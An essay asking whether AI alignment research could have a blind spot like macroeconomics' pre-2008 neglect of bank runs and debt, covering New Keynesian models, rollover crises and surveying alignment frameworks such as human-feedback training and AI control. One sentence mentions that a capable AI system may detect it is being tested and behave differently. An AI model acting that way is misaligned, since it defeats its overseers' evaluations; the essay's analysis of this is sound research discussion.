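# Could alignment research have a blind spot like macroeconomics' omission of finance?

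## The question and the two fields

Macroeconomics is the study of whole economies, including how much they produce, how many people have work, how fast prices rise, and what governments and central banks can do about them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the models that macroeconomists used for policy advice gave almost no role to banks, debt or panics, which were the sources of the crisis. AI alignment is a much younger field, in which researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. These researchers also work with simplified pictures of their subject. Do those pictures leave out something as important as finance turned out to be for economists? Nobody seems to have treated the question at length, so an answer has to draw on both economists' writing about their own failure and alignment researchers' work.

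### Macroeconomics before and after 2008

Macroeconomics took shape in the 1940s as part of the response to the Great Depression, and its founders hoped to learn enough to prevent another one. Robert Lucas gave this history in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2003. Lucas, of the University of Chicago, had helped to lead the rebuilding of the field in the 1970s, and he thought macroeconomics had fulfilled its founders' hope: "Its central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes". He added that it had been solved for decades.

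People now quote that sentence as a piece of hubris. The argument behind it was narrower. Lucas imagined a single consumer, standing for all Americans, whose spending grows along a steady trend but wobbles around it, and asked what share of consumption would make up to this person for having to live with the wobble. Under standard assumptions the share is approximately

λ = ½γσ²

where σ is the standard deviation of (the logarithm of) consumption around its trend and γ measures how much the consumer dislikes risk. For the United States between 1947 and 2001, σ was 0.032. With γ set at 1, λ comes to about 0.0005, or one-twentieth of one percent of consumption. Ending a 10 percent inflation, by comparison, was worth about 1 percent of income on Lucas's estimate. He went through a series of objections to the small number, such as the fact that recessions hit some people far harder than others,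 and still thought it unrealistic to hope for more than a tenth of a percent from better policy against the business cycle. The large gains lay in taxes and incentives.

Lucas was therefore claiming that policy as good as that of the previous fifty years left little to gain from further smoothing. He said openly that those years were his benchmark, and he gave economists part of the credit for them. But a σ measured on years without a depression does not account for the risk of one. The formula also leaves out banks, though Lucas remarks in a parenthesis that a central bank holding money growth steady would have to prevent or offset instability in private banking.

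Others were confident too. *Modern Macroeconomics in Practice*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, described the field as firmly grounded in economic theory and credited thirty years of theory with improvements in policy, including more independent central banks and the adoption of inflation targets. In August 2008, a month before Lehman Brothers failed, Olivier Blanchard complained in *The State of Macro* of "extremism and herding" among his colleagues but concluded that "the state of macro is good".

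Lenders had been pulling their money out of the shadow banks, firms that do much of what banks do but outside the regulated deposit-taking system, and a deep recession followed. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, counted the crisis among the hardest challenges for policymakers since the Depression. The Fed invoked emergency powers it had not used since the 1930s. Commercial banks' reserves rose from $50 billion when Lehman failed to about $800 billion by the end of the year (Lucas 2009, *In defence of the dismal science*). Two years later, with unemployment still high, Bernanke (2010) conceded in *Implications of the Financial Crisis for Economics* that the standard models had not predicted the crisis and could not easily accommodate financial instability. Most were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which follow households and firms through time as random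 shocks hit the economy. Bernanke still thought the models useful for the ordinary times for which economists had designed them.

Blanchard also stands by his 2008 verdict. In a footnote to *Convergence?*, which looks back over forty years of the field, Blanchard (2025) admits that the profession "had missed the complexity and importance of the financial system", but he defends the verdict because, he argues, economists were building a structure they could add to later.

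### Alignment research at the end of 2026

Companies train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can differ from what the trainers wanted. A capable system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Much alignment research addresses these two problems.

Much alignment research takes place inside the companies that build the strongest AI systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits also do this work, including LawZero, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Apollo Research, which tests the companies' systems for deception. So do university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, one of the older ones, and a few public programmes, including one funded by the British research agency ARIA. The field is small. About 1,250 people worldwide worked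 on AI safety in 2025, of which alignment is only a part, while the leading AI companies had more than 17,000 employees combined.

These people work within several alignment frameworks, each a way of posing the problem together with methods for attacking it. Training on human feedback, which goes back to 2017, adjusts a system towards the answers that human judges prefer. In deliberative alignment, developers give the system written principles and train it to reason from them before it acts. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check unaided, usually with the help of more trusted AI systems. Researchers on AI control try to prevent serious harm even if a system has bad aims, mostly by monitoring what it does and what it writes while reasoning. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for the representations that produce a given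 behaviour. In assistance games, a system starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it by interacting with them.

A smaller group wants mathematical guarantees or safer designs in place of trial and error. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "guardian" system that would verify another system's actions before allowing them. In November 2025, after AI had advanced faster than its staff expected, the programme dropped the guardian prototype and turned to making verification tools. LawZero is working on a system that predicts and assesses but does not act.

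The word "model" can mislead anyone who moves between the two fields. For an economist it means a set of equations that represents an economy, while for an alignment researcher it usually means the AI system itself. The alignment counterpart of an economist's model is the framework, with its tests and imagined failures, because researchers reason from these when they advise a company on whether a system is safe to release.

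Lucas said macroeconomics had solved the problem of preventing depressions, but few alignment researchers would say their own problem is solved. The companies acknowledge that today's methods may not carry over to much more capable systems, and they plan to hand a growing share of the problem to AI. If alignment research has an omission like the one in macroeconomics, complacency about the whole problem is probably not the reason. But researchers who know the problem is unsolved could still be overlooking part of it.

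### What counts as a blind spot

Economists and their critics have used "failure" for several different things since 2008, and only one of them is of use here. Call a mechanism a blind spot of a field when three conditions hold:

1. The mechanism matters to outcomes.
2. The models that the field relies on for advice lack it.
3. The field's working methods, and not evidence against the mechanism, explain why they lack it.

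The question is whether macroeconomics omitted finance from the models people use for advice, so journal articles about finance don't settle it. Bernanke had spent much of his academic career studying how credit amplifies booms and slumps, but hardly any of the ordinary advice depended on that work.

Failing to predict when a crisis will happen is not a blind spot. After the crash the Queen asked why no one had predicted it, and Lucas replied, in effect, that no one ever will, because traders would act on any formula that reliably forecast crises a week ahead, and prices would fall a week sooner. The economist John Kay found this kind of answer unsatisfactory, but Lucas has the stronger argument about timing. He is less convincing when he defends the reassuring simulations that a Fed governor presented in the summer of 2007 on the ground that they forecast what would happen *if no crisis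 occurred*. Such a forecast contains no information about how likely a crisis is or what is making it more likely. Doctors measure blood pressure to assess the risk of a heart attack, even though they can't predict its date. In *On DSGE Models* (2018), the economists Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, who build and defend these models, concede that the models gave no sign that the American economy was becoming more vulnerable. In alignment research, likewise, a wrong guess about the year in which AI systems will acquire some ability would be an ordinary error.

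The definition also excludes risks that nobody could have conceived, but economists had long known about runs. Bernanke points out that runs had been a central topic since Henry Thornton and Walter Bagehot wrote about them in the nineteenth century, and that the Fed followed Bagehot's 1873 advice when it lent to stem the panic. He thinks the mistake was not recognising that a run could happen outside ordinary banks, and he blames regulation and management much more than economic research. But because economists already had the idea, its absence from their main models is harder to excuse. Lawrence Christiano's lecture slides, *Rollover Crisis in DSGE Models*, attribute the omission to a common belief that deposit insurance had made bank runs a thing of the past, which modellers had "baked" into their equations. Shadow banks had no deposit insurance. George Akerlof (2019), in *What They Were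 Thinking Then*, looks further back, to the years after Keynes's *General Theory*, when the economists who turned the book into a standard theory threw out many of its insights. He says one result was an "immense regulatory inertia" while the financial system changed.

This restriction is useful in practice because, if people could have conceived of a blind spot, there is some hope of finding it in advance, perhaps in a neighbouring discipline or an old book.

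A blind spot is hardest to distinguish from a decision to leave out a mechanism because good evidence showed its effect was small. An engineer who ignores the moon's pull when designing a bridge has no blind spot, because a calculation can show that the pull is too small to matter. Christiano and his co-authors say that macroeconomists had similar grounds for leaving out finance. Between the Second World War and 2008, recessions on both sides of the Atlantic had shown little connection with trouble in financial markets. Some modellers had also included financial frictions, which are features of lending and borrowing, such as collateral limits, that let financial conditions affect output. Including them changed the results only modestly.

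If that evidence was good, finance fails the third condition and the comparison loses its starting point. The evidence was real, but the frictions that the modellers had tested were mainly limits on what borrowers could obtain. In a run, lenders refuse to lend, each because the others may refuse, and Christiano and colleagues themselves put runs in a separate class, among the frictions that arise inside financial institutions. We can learn little about runs from a small measured effect of limits on borrowers, especially when the data come from decades without a general run. Good evidence that a mechanism is small has to come from conditions in which it had a chance to operate. By that standard the omission of runs qualifies as a blind spot, although defenders of the models can fairly say that habit and convenience were not the only reasons for it.

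### Four possible causes

The harshest critics mainly blame economists' working methods for the omission of finance. In *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics*, Colander, Föllmer and colleagues (2009) fault the profession for its attachment to models that "by design" disregard what drives real markets. The critics' complaints and what the models' defenders admit point to four causes that one can look for in another field.

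Tractability is how easily researchers can solve, measure or test a problem with the methods they have, and it leads to omissions when they drop what those methods can't handle. A mechanism that operates only in a crisis looks negligible in evidence from calm periods. In a model monoculture, most of a field relies on one family of models or methods, so whatever that family leaves out is missing from nearly all the field's advice. Groupthink is the tendency of a cohesive group of similar people to reason within one paradigm without questioning its premises.

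Finding one of these four causes in a field does not prove that the field has omitted anything important, because all four also occur in research that is going well. Researchers have to simplify, and Blanchard, who worries about an echo chamber, still thinks it is mostly good that macroeconomists have converged on one class of models, since it gives them something in common to build on. According to Bernanke, models without much finance in them were part of the thinking that helped bring two decades of low inflation and stability from the mid-1980s. An observer who had found all four causes among macroeconomists in 1995 would have had reason for suspicion, but could not have told from the causes alone whether the field was missing banking, something else, or nothing.

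Alignment research may likewise be neglecting interaction among many AI systems, failures that models and their safeguards share, or the competition and institutions around AI. For each of these, someone has to show that it matters, that the frameworks behind current advice leave it out, and that nobody has already tested it fairly and found its effect small.

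## What macroeconomic models left out before 2008

Before the crisis, the New Keynesian model was the one that most macroeconomists learned, extended and used for advice. Its simplest version has only three equations, so anyone can check whether it leaves out finance by reading them. According to Galí (2018), in *The State of New Keynesian Economics*, universities all over the world were teaching the model in August 2007, when the first signs of the crisis appeared, and it formed the core of the larger DSGE models at central banks. The model is Keynesian because prices adjust slowly, which gives the central bank some power over output in the short run. Clarida, Galí and Gertler (1999), in *The Science of Monetary Policy*, explain that it is new because its equations come from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead.

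### The three equations

The first equation describes spending:

ỹₜ = Eₜ[ỹₜ₊₁] − (1/σ)(iₜ − Eₜ[πₜ₊₁] − rₜⁿ)

The subscript t marks the period, usually a quarter of a year, and Eₜ stands for what people in that period expect. The output gap, ỹₜ, is the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it would produce if all prices could adjust at once. The interest rate is iₜ and inflation is πₜ, so iₜ − Eₜ[πₜ₊₁] is the real interest rate, the cost of borrowing after allowing for expected inflation. The natural rate, rₜⁿ, is what the real rate would be if prices were fully flexible. Here σ measures how reluctant households are to shift spending from one period to another, whereas in Lucas's formula it measured fluctuations in consumption. When the real rate is above the natural rate, households put off spending and output falls below its natural level.

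The second equation describes how firms set prices:

πₜ = βEₜ[πₜ₊₁] + κỹₜ

Here β, which is slightly below 1, is the weight that households give to the next period relative to this one, and κ measures how strongly inflation responds to the output gap. The equation uses the economist Guillermo Calvo's assumption that in every period each firm faces a fixed probability of having to keep its old price. If that probability is 0.75 a quarter, the average price lasts a year. A firm that can change its price has to consider the costs it will face while the new price lasts, so expected inflation appears on the right-hand side.

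The third equation is a rule for the central bank:

iₜ = φ_π πₜ + φ_y ŷₜ + vₜ

The bank responds to inflation with strength φ_π and to ŷₜ, the percentage distance of output from its long-run level, with strength φ_y. The term vₜ represents any departure from the bank's usual practice. John Taylor, who proposed rules of this kind, used 1.5 for φ_π and 0.5 for φ_y. Galí and Gertler (2007), in *Macroeconomic Modeling for Monetary Policy Evaluation*, report that a rule with these values describes American policy in the late 1980s well. φ_π has to be above 1 because otherwise the bank would raise its rate by less than the rise in inflation, and the real rate would fall when the bank needed to restrain spending.

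Suppose the central bank cuts its interest rate. Few firms change their prices right away, so expected inflation hardly moves and the real rate drops. Households bring their spending forward, output rises above its natural level, and the firms that can change their prices raise them. The bank then raises its rate in response to the higher inflation.

These equations determine output, inflation and the interest rate. The other symbols are constants, benchmarks or outside disturbances. No symbol represents debt, leverage (a borrower's assets relative to the borrower's own money) or the capital that protects a bank against losses. The equations have only one interest rate, so a bank close to failure borrows at the same rate as the government.

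Leaving out finance affects the models' policy advice. In the basic model, if slow price adjustment is the economy's only flaw, a central bank that holds inflation at zero also keeps output at its natural level and can do no better. Economists call this the "divine coincidence". Galí stresses that this is a special case and that other flaws bring back the trade-off between inflation and output. But a central banker who took the basic case literally would see no reason to act on a lending boom as long as inflation stayed on target.

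The model can still produce a deep slump if the economist supplies the cause. In one of Galí's simulations, the natural rate of interest drops from 4 percent to −4 percent for six periods. The central bank can't cut its own rate below zero, so the real rate stays too high, and output and inflation fall sharply unless the bank can commit to low rates later. The shock could represent a financial panic, but nothing that happened earlier in the model, such as years of reckless lending, makes it more likely.

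### Why one household cannot be in debt

The spending equation comes from the saving decision of a representative agent, in this case a single household that stands for all of them. Economists chose it mainly because it makes the model tractable. Its consequence for debt takes one line of arithmetic. In an economy that doesn't borrow from abroad, every debt is also somebody's asset. Write D₁ for the net debt of the first household, D₂ for that of the second and so on, with a minus sign for net lenders. Then

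D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N = 0

If all households are identical, each has the same net debt to the others. Those debts must sum to zero, so each household's debt is zero. Galí says that such an economy has "neither savers nor borrowers", even when nothing hinders lending. Households could lend to firms, but they also receive the firms' profits, so they would in effect be lending to themselves.

Debts and claims cancel in the real world too when they are added up across everyone. Eggertsson and Krugman (2012), in *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap*, infer that the level of debt matters only if its distribution matters, which it does when people deep in debt face limits that others do not. Between 2000 and 2008, household debt rose from 96 to 128 percent of personal income in the United States and from 69 to 130 percent in Spain. If lenders then decide that less debt is safe, borrowers have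 to cut their spending to pay down what they owe. Savers could make up for it by spending more, but the interest rate may have to fall below zero before they do. None of this can happen in a model with only one household, because the borrower and the saver are the same person.

Eggertsson and Krugman say that they, too, treated everyone as alike in their earlier papers. They used a sudden change in everyone's preferences to represent the shock that pushed interest rates to zero. They now think of that change as a proxy for a debt crisis, which is more realistic but harder to model.

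### The larger models

Galí and Gertler describe the three-equation model as too sparse for actual policy simulations. Central banks used bigger models, most of which descend from one that Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans fitted to American data from 1965 to 1995 in *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy* (2005). They first estimated that after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly loosens policy, output, consumption and investment rise slowly, peak after about a year and a half, and return to where they started after about three years. In the three-equation model, they jump at once.

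To reproduce the slow rise, the three economists added obstacles to quick adjustment. Households form habits, so their satisfaction from consumption depends on what they consumed before. Changing the pace of investment is costly. Wages, like prices, are slow to adjust, and firms can run their machines harder instead of renting new ones at a higher cost. With these additions, the model matched the data well even though prices stayed fixed for only about two quarters on average and wages for about three.

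This model has a lender. Firms must pay their workers before production, so they borrow the wage bill from a financial intermediary that holds households' deposits, and repay it with interest at the end of the period. It is thus an exaggeration to say that the pre-crisis models had no banks. But the intermediary only passes money along. It matters because a higher interest rate makes labour more expensive for firms. It has no long-term assets that could lose value and no capital to exhaust, and its depositors never have a reason to panic. Christiano and colleagues note in their later account of the model that the household never reaches a limit on its own borrowing either. The only unexpected events in the model are changes in monetary policy.

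Frank Smets of the European Central Bank and Raf Wouters of the National Bank of Belgium built on the same core, first for the euro area and then for the United States. *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters 2003), a draft of the paper published in 2007, lists the US model's frictions: sticky prices and wages, consumption habits, costs of adjusting investment, variable use of capital, and fixed costs in production. In *The Smets-Wouters Model*, a set of lectures for graduate students, Whelan (2016) counts the US and euro area papers among the most cited in economics in recent years, and says that the European Central Bank and others have used models like these for policy analysis.

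Smets and Wouters fitted the 2007 model to seven quarterly data series: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate (the Fed's policy rate). None of these measures house prices, debt or the interest rate that risky borrowers pay. Seven kinds of random shock drive the model, and six of them affect productivity, government and other outside spending, investment, firms' price mark-ups, wage mark-ups and monetary policy.

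The seventh shock is the closest that the model comes to financial trouble. Smets and Wouters call it a "risk premium" shock. It drives a wedge between the central bank's rate and the return that people require before they will spend or invest, so a large one looks rather like a credit crunch. But nobody's debts affect the wedge. Each quarter it equals a fraction of its value in the quarter before, plus a random draw. Whelan points out that one can equally read it as a change in households' taste for saving, and lists the large number of unexplained and often persistent shocks among the weaknesses of such models. An economist who fitted the model to data from a panic would find a big risk-premium shock, but the model would not explain what caused it.

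### The missing mechanism: a rollover crisis

Banks commonly finance long-term assets with short-term debt. Before 2008 the shadow banks did so on a huge scale. They held securities backed by mortgages, which pay out over many years as homeowners repay their mortgages, and financed them with loans that came due within months. To repay each loan, a shadow bank had to either take out a new one, which bankers call rolling over the debt, or sell assets. In ordinary times shadow banks routinely rolled over their debt.

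American house prices rose about two and a half times between 1991 and 2006, then began to fall in mid-2006, which reduced the value of the mortgage securities. Christiano and colleagues use a stylised example to show how a modest loss of this kind could bring down the whole system. In the example, all the shadow banks together owe 100. Their lenders could lose money if the banks' assets would sell for less than 100 in a fire sale, with every bank selling at once.

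| | Value of assets | Debts | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before house prices fall, normal market | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Before house prices fall, fire sale | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| After house prices fall, normal market | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| After house prices fall, fire sale | 95 | 100 | −5 |

At first, a fire sale would still raise enough to repay everybody, so a lender has no reason to stay away even if she expects all the others to, and no run can occur. Then the assets lose 10. The banks are still solvent in a normal market, with 10 to spare, but a fire sale would now raise only 95. A run is possible whenever the fire-sale value of the assets is less than the debt. Since a fire sale costs the banks 15 in both cases, this happens when the normal value of the assets drops below 115.

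Crossing that line does not by itself cause a run. If lenders expect one another to renew their loans, they renew them, and the banks carry on with a net worth of 10. But if each lender expects the rest to refuse, it expects the banks to have to sell everything, which would wipe out their net worth, so it refuses too. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to act differently. The bad outcome is called a rollover crisis.

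Christiano imagines a depositor called Jane, who expects a fire sale and a loss on the loan she has already made. Refusing to lend again won't undo that loss, so she needs another reason to refuse. In the model behind the example, which Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki published in 2015, bankers can run off with part of the assets, and they will do so if they have no net worth of their own at stake. Jane therefore won't lend to a bank that she expects to have no net worth.

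The fire-sale price is low because all the banks that understand the securities are selling them. A single bank in trouble could sell to the others at close to the normal price. When they all have to sell, the buyers are outsiders who demand a discount for assets they have little experience with. Christiano remarks that such buyers tend to complain that the securities are complex and opaque, when the real problem is their own inexperience.

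The fire sale also lowers the value of similar assets held by other financial firms. With less net worth, these firms can borrow and lend less. Businesses that depended on their credit invest less, households cut spending, and output falls. The original loss was a twelfth of the banks' assets. In the three-equation model, a shock half as large always has half the effect, but here the banks would have been safe from a run after a loss of 4 and exposed to one after a loss of 6.

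Economists still disagree about how much of the crisis was a run of this kind. Christiano contrasts his account with one he associates with Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, in which the mortgage assets were fundamentally bad. Eggertsson and Krugman cite work by the same pair suggesting that differences in household debt between American counties explain much of where unemployment was high. If that account is closer to the truth, the pre-crisis models do no better, because they left out household debt as well as bank debt.

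### What economists already had

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave the old idea of a bank run its classic formal model in 1983, and later models of rollover crises build on theirs. In their model, a bank promises depositors their money on demand but invests it in projects that lose value if ended early. Suppose 100 people have each deposited 1, and the bank's projects will pay 120 if it waits but only 80 if it liquidates them now. If 20 people need their money today, the bank liquidates a quarter of its projects to pay them. The rest will pay 90, which is more than the 80 it still owes, so the other depositors can safely wait. But if everyone asks for their money today, the first 80 people get it and the last 20 get nothing, so a depositor who expects a run has reason to withdraw before the others.

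Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw, since the last person in the queue is as safe as the first. A rollover crisis happens when lenders decline to make new loans to the bank, but in both models a bank can fail because people expect it to.

The financial accelerator, which Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist set out in full in 1999, works through firms that borrow. A lender has to spend money to find out what a failed borrower has left. The less of its own money a firm has in a project, the more the lender has to worry about this cost, and the higher the interest rate it charges. If a firm has machinery worth 100, half of it bought on credit, a 10 percent fall in the price of machinery cuts the firm's own stake from 50 to 40, or by 20 percent. Lenders then charge the firm more, it invests less, demand for machinery weakens and the price falls again.

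Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, show how little one has to change in the Smets-Wouters model to add this loop. Leaving random shocks aside, the central relation is

Eₜ[Rᵏₜ₊₁] − Rₜ = ζ(qₜ + kₜ − nₜ)

The left side is the gap between the return firms expect on their capital, Rᵏ, and the safe interest rate, R. On the right, q is the price of capital, k its quantity and n the firms' net worth, all in logarithms, so the bracket measures leverage. The coefficient ζ determines how much lenders charge for leverage. A second new equation tracks net worth, which grows when capital earns a good return and shrinks with the cost of debt. If ζ is zero and there are no financial shocks, the model with the accelerator reverts to the original Smets-Wouters model, in which leverage has no effect.

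The model would still not have included a run if ζ had been set above zero. Its lenders keep lending to weakened firms, but at a higher interest rate, and the banks between lenders and firms are never at risk.

Macroeconomists thus omitted finance from their standard model even though economists already had theories of it. The theory of runs was kept apart from models of the whole economy, while the theory of credit could be added to them as an optional extra. Gertler had helped to create the theory of credit, yet in July 2007 he and Galí presented, as the standard framework for monetary policy, a model in which "both capital and insurance markets are perfect". They knew that this left out financial imperfections, which they list near the end as the last of three "new directions", after the timing of price changes and frictions in the labour market. They also mention several recent models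 that included these imperfections to study how monetary policy could soften financial crises.

Whelan thinks it unfair to blame the modellers for everything that followed. The major central banks had departments that monitored banks and financial markets, and those departments failed to see the danger too. Models were also only part of the advice, and Galí and Gertler say themselves that models were nowhere close to replacing informal judgement in monetary policy. But the standard model had no variable through which a supervisor's worry about shadow banks in 2007 could change the forecast for output, so someone would have had to adjust the forecast by hand.

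## Simplifying assumptions that remove a mechanism

Economists knew about bank runs, and some had worked out how credit deepens a slump, but the standard model left out both, partly because models that included them were too difficult to solve. In *Where Danger Lurks*, Blanchard (2014) argued that economists first left out what they couldn't solve and then came to believe in the simplified version. The techniques economists use, he wrote, "affect our thinking in deep and not always conscious ways".

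### From a hard problem to a single agent

Since the 1970s, macroeconomists have built their models from people who plan ahead. How much a household saves today depends on the wages, prices and interest rates it expects for years to come, and these depend in turn on what all households decide today. Economists usually solve such problems with dynamic programming, which splits a long plan into one-period choices and finds the best choice now, assuming the later choices will also be the best. The method needs a list of everything about the present that matters for the future. A single household's wealth may be enough, but for a million households with different debts and opinions the list has millions of entries, which makes an exact solution infeasible.

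According to Colander and colleagues, researchers make dynamic programming tractable by assuming a representative agent with rational expectations, meaning that the agent's forecasts agree with the economist's own model. In such a model, nobody is deeper in debt than anyone else or holds a different view of how the economy works. Colander and colleagues find the lack of disagreement odd, since economists themselves disagree about how the economy works. A lone agent also never has to guess what others will do, so coordination failures, in which each person acts sensibly given what the others are doing and everyone ends up worse off, are "necessarily absent from, and alien to, such a methodology".

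Their example of what gets lost is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many investors had adopted automated strategies that sold shares when prices fell, in order to limit losses. This works for one investor if the rest of the market carries on as before, so studying one investor's strategy could not have revealed the danger. But so many investors were using it that a small fall in prices set off mass selling, and American share indices lost about 20 percent in a day.

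Colander and colleagues joke that an economist would find it easier to calculate a representative husband's optimal path of infidelity than to study the flows of money between banks as a network. They also say that economists adopted the representative agent in the 1970s without any debate about method, just after a long discussion had shown how little one can deduce about totals from the behaviour of individuals. Deirdre McCloskey told them that using a representative agent became a rule "because Tom and Bob said so", presumably meaning Thomas Sargent and Robert Lucas.

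The critics overstate one step in this argument. *A Macroeconomic Model with Financial Panics* (Gertler, Kiyotaki and Prestipino, 2020) adds rollover crises to an otherwise conventional New Keynesian model while keeping a version of the representative household. Each household is a large family of workers and bankers who share everything they consume, an assumption made to keep the model tractable. The families are all alike, and they allow for the chance of default when they lend. Runs still happen because each family decides separately whether to renew its deposits, and its best choice depends on what the other families do. A coordination failure therefore requires many decision-makers, but they can be identical.

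So the representative household did not by itself condemn macroeconomists to models without runs. They also had to change how they solved the models.

### Linear approximation

Blanchard says the usual way of solving macroeconomic models made sense only if small shocks had small effects and a shock twice as big had twice the effect. Economists made this assumption, called linearity, for technical reasons. A model with rational expectations is very difficult to solve when a small fall in house prices can sometimes have an enormous effect, and for a long time solving one was often impossible.

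In practice economists find the model's steady state, where the economy would settle if no more shocks arrived, and replace every curve in the model by the straight line that touches it there. If f(x) is the effect of a shock of size x, they work with

f(x) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)x

where f′(0) is the slope at the steady state.

The shadow banks in the earlier example show what this leaves out. A run on them became possible once they had lost more than 5. Suppose each unit of loss lowers output by 0.1, and a run lowers it by another 5. A loss of 10 followed by a run then lowers output by 6, but the straight-line approximation predicts a fall of 1. The approximation is exactly right for losses up to 5, so an economist who checked it against small shocks would find no error. Adding terms for curvature wouldn't help, because the true relation is a straight line up to a loss of 5.

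Linear equations also can't represent a rollover crisis, in which the same starting point can lead to either calm or panic. A set of linear equations has one solution, none, or infinitely many, but never exactly two.

According to Brunnermeier and Sannikov's *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, the financial accelerator and its main rival, both classic theories of credit, also used linear approximations around the steady state. Brunnermeier and Sannikov solved their own model in full. In it, experts who manage capital well have to borrow from households who would manage it less well. Near the steady state, an expert who makes a loss can rebuild her wealth by paying herself less for a while, without having to sell anything, so shocks are not amplified at all. After a run of bad luck, she has no payouts left to cut. She and the other experts then have to sell capital, and the fire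 sale amplifies their losses.

At least part of the evidence that financial frictions were unimportant could therefore have come from the solution method. Modellers who included these frictions before 2008 had found only modest effects, and critics complained that the amplification was too small to explain the data. But the modellers were measuring amplification close to the one point where Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model has none. A later review by Uhlig (2023) and colleagues solves a single model by several methods and similarly finds that the linear approximation omits important dynamics and gives biased estimates of how the economy responds to a shock.

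Once Gertler and colleagues dropped the approximation, the same shock in their model could be harmless when banks were strong but make a bank run possible when they were weak. This helped them reproduce what happened from late 2008 to early 2009, when investment fell by nearly 40 percent without a large external shock to the economy.

Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Blanchard says that economists' generally benign view of fluctuations remained dominant even after they had developed techniques for nonlinear models. They knew that foreign investors could all try to leave a country at once, as had happened in Latin America and Asia, but they treated this as a problem for emerging markets. At some universities, students could specialise in macroeconomics without learning what an exchange rate is. A few people objected, including the Cambridge economist Frank Hahn, who kept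 telling Blanchard how much he detested linear models, Blanchard's included, and called them "Mickey Mouse" models.

### Hard and soft research

In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, Akerlof (2020) argues that economists keep preferring problems they can solve neatly because their profession rewards "hard" work over "soft" work, where hard means precise, not difficult. Important topics that can only be studied in a soft way are therefore neglected, and these are the sins of omission in his title. He wants journals and universities to become much more tolerant about what they publish and whom they promote.

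Such a bias could sustain itself without anybody intending it. Referees agree more readily on whether a proof is correct than on whether its subject matters. Economists owe part of their standing among social scientists to mathematics, so a less mathematical paper can seem lower in status. Most of the people who judge new work rose by meeting the same standard. New ideas probably suffer most, since they tend to start out vague. Researchers also have a reason to specialise narrowly, because it is easier to be precise about a small subject.

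Akerlof had used the 2008 crisis as an example in the slides for a 2017 talk. He cited Raghuram Rajan on finance, real estate and macroeconomics, three specialities that a mortgage crisis involves, and Ricardo Caballero on the "core" and the "periphery" of macroeconomics. In *Macroeconomics after the Crisis* (2010), Caballero identifies the core with the DSGE approach and says that researchers in the periphery study single mechanisms, such as fire sales, bubbles and runs, and mostly reach qualitative conclusions. He credits the periphery with the ideas that policymakers used to contain the crisis. He thinks the core stayed dominant because its models produce exact numbers for how the economy will respond to a shock, and economists find this precision almost addictive.

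Before finance, economists left economies of scale out of their models. In the 1940s and 1950s, development economists argued that poor countries could be trapped in poverty. A large modern shoe factory would lose money if it were built alone, because its workers can't buy all the shoes, but it might be profitable if many other industries were growing at the same time. The argument depends on economies of scale, which imply large firms with power over prices, and nobody then knew how to put such firms into a formal model of a whole economy. According to Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, economists never refuted the idea, but by the 1970s, when he was a student, it seemed meaningless to them. In his account, it made sense to them again only after they had learned some modelling tricks.

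Krugman compares this to European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, along with men whose mouths were in their stomachs. As mapmakers raised their standards, they stopped using second-hand reports, and the interior went blank, losing even its real rivers, until explorers with instruments got there. Krugman still thinks economists are basically right to insist on models, and his own example supports him, since formal models brought the lost idea back. But that took about two decades, and a field that advises governments may not be able to wait that long.

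Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, apply Akerlof's argument to research on the very long-term future, where nobody can collect the data that a hard study needs. They call the preference for hardness the main barrier keeping academic economists out of the subject.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a related complaint about his own field. He retells the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Wentworth had hoped that alignment research would settle on a good paradigm and speed up, but he describes that hope as basically dead because, in his view, most researchers work on what is easy. Like Akerlof, he thinks researchers choose problems that suit their methods. Akerlof's remedy is more tolerance of imprecise work, whereas Wentworth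 would like more people to attempt very difficult theoretical problems.

One researcher's impression is weak evidence about a whole field, but a comment under *The Field of AI Alignment* suggests one way a line of work can lose people even though nobody has shown that its questions are unimportant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had articulated and promoted agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal reasoner would be and do. The commenter writes that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed.

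### What alignment frameworks hold fixed

One can check an alignment framework for missing mechanisms as one would an economic model, by looking at what it allows to vary. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for this kind of scrutiny of both the assumptions behind alignment research and the other work forgone to pursue its technical approaches.

Training on human feedback is the easiest to examine because it has an explicit equation. *T-POP* (2025) lists the usual stages. Developers first train a system on good examples. They then collect people's rankings of its answers and fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Finally they adjust the system so that its answers score well with the reward model. Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about where preferences come from. In the standard one, set out for instance in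 *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), every answer y to a request x has a true reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)])

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the reward of y₁ increases relative to the other. The rewards are unknown, as the paper's title says, but the equation assumes that they exist and that one scale of reward applies to everyone.

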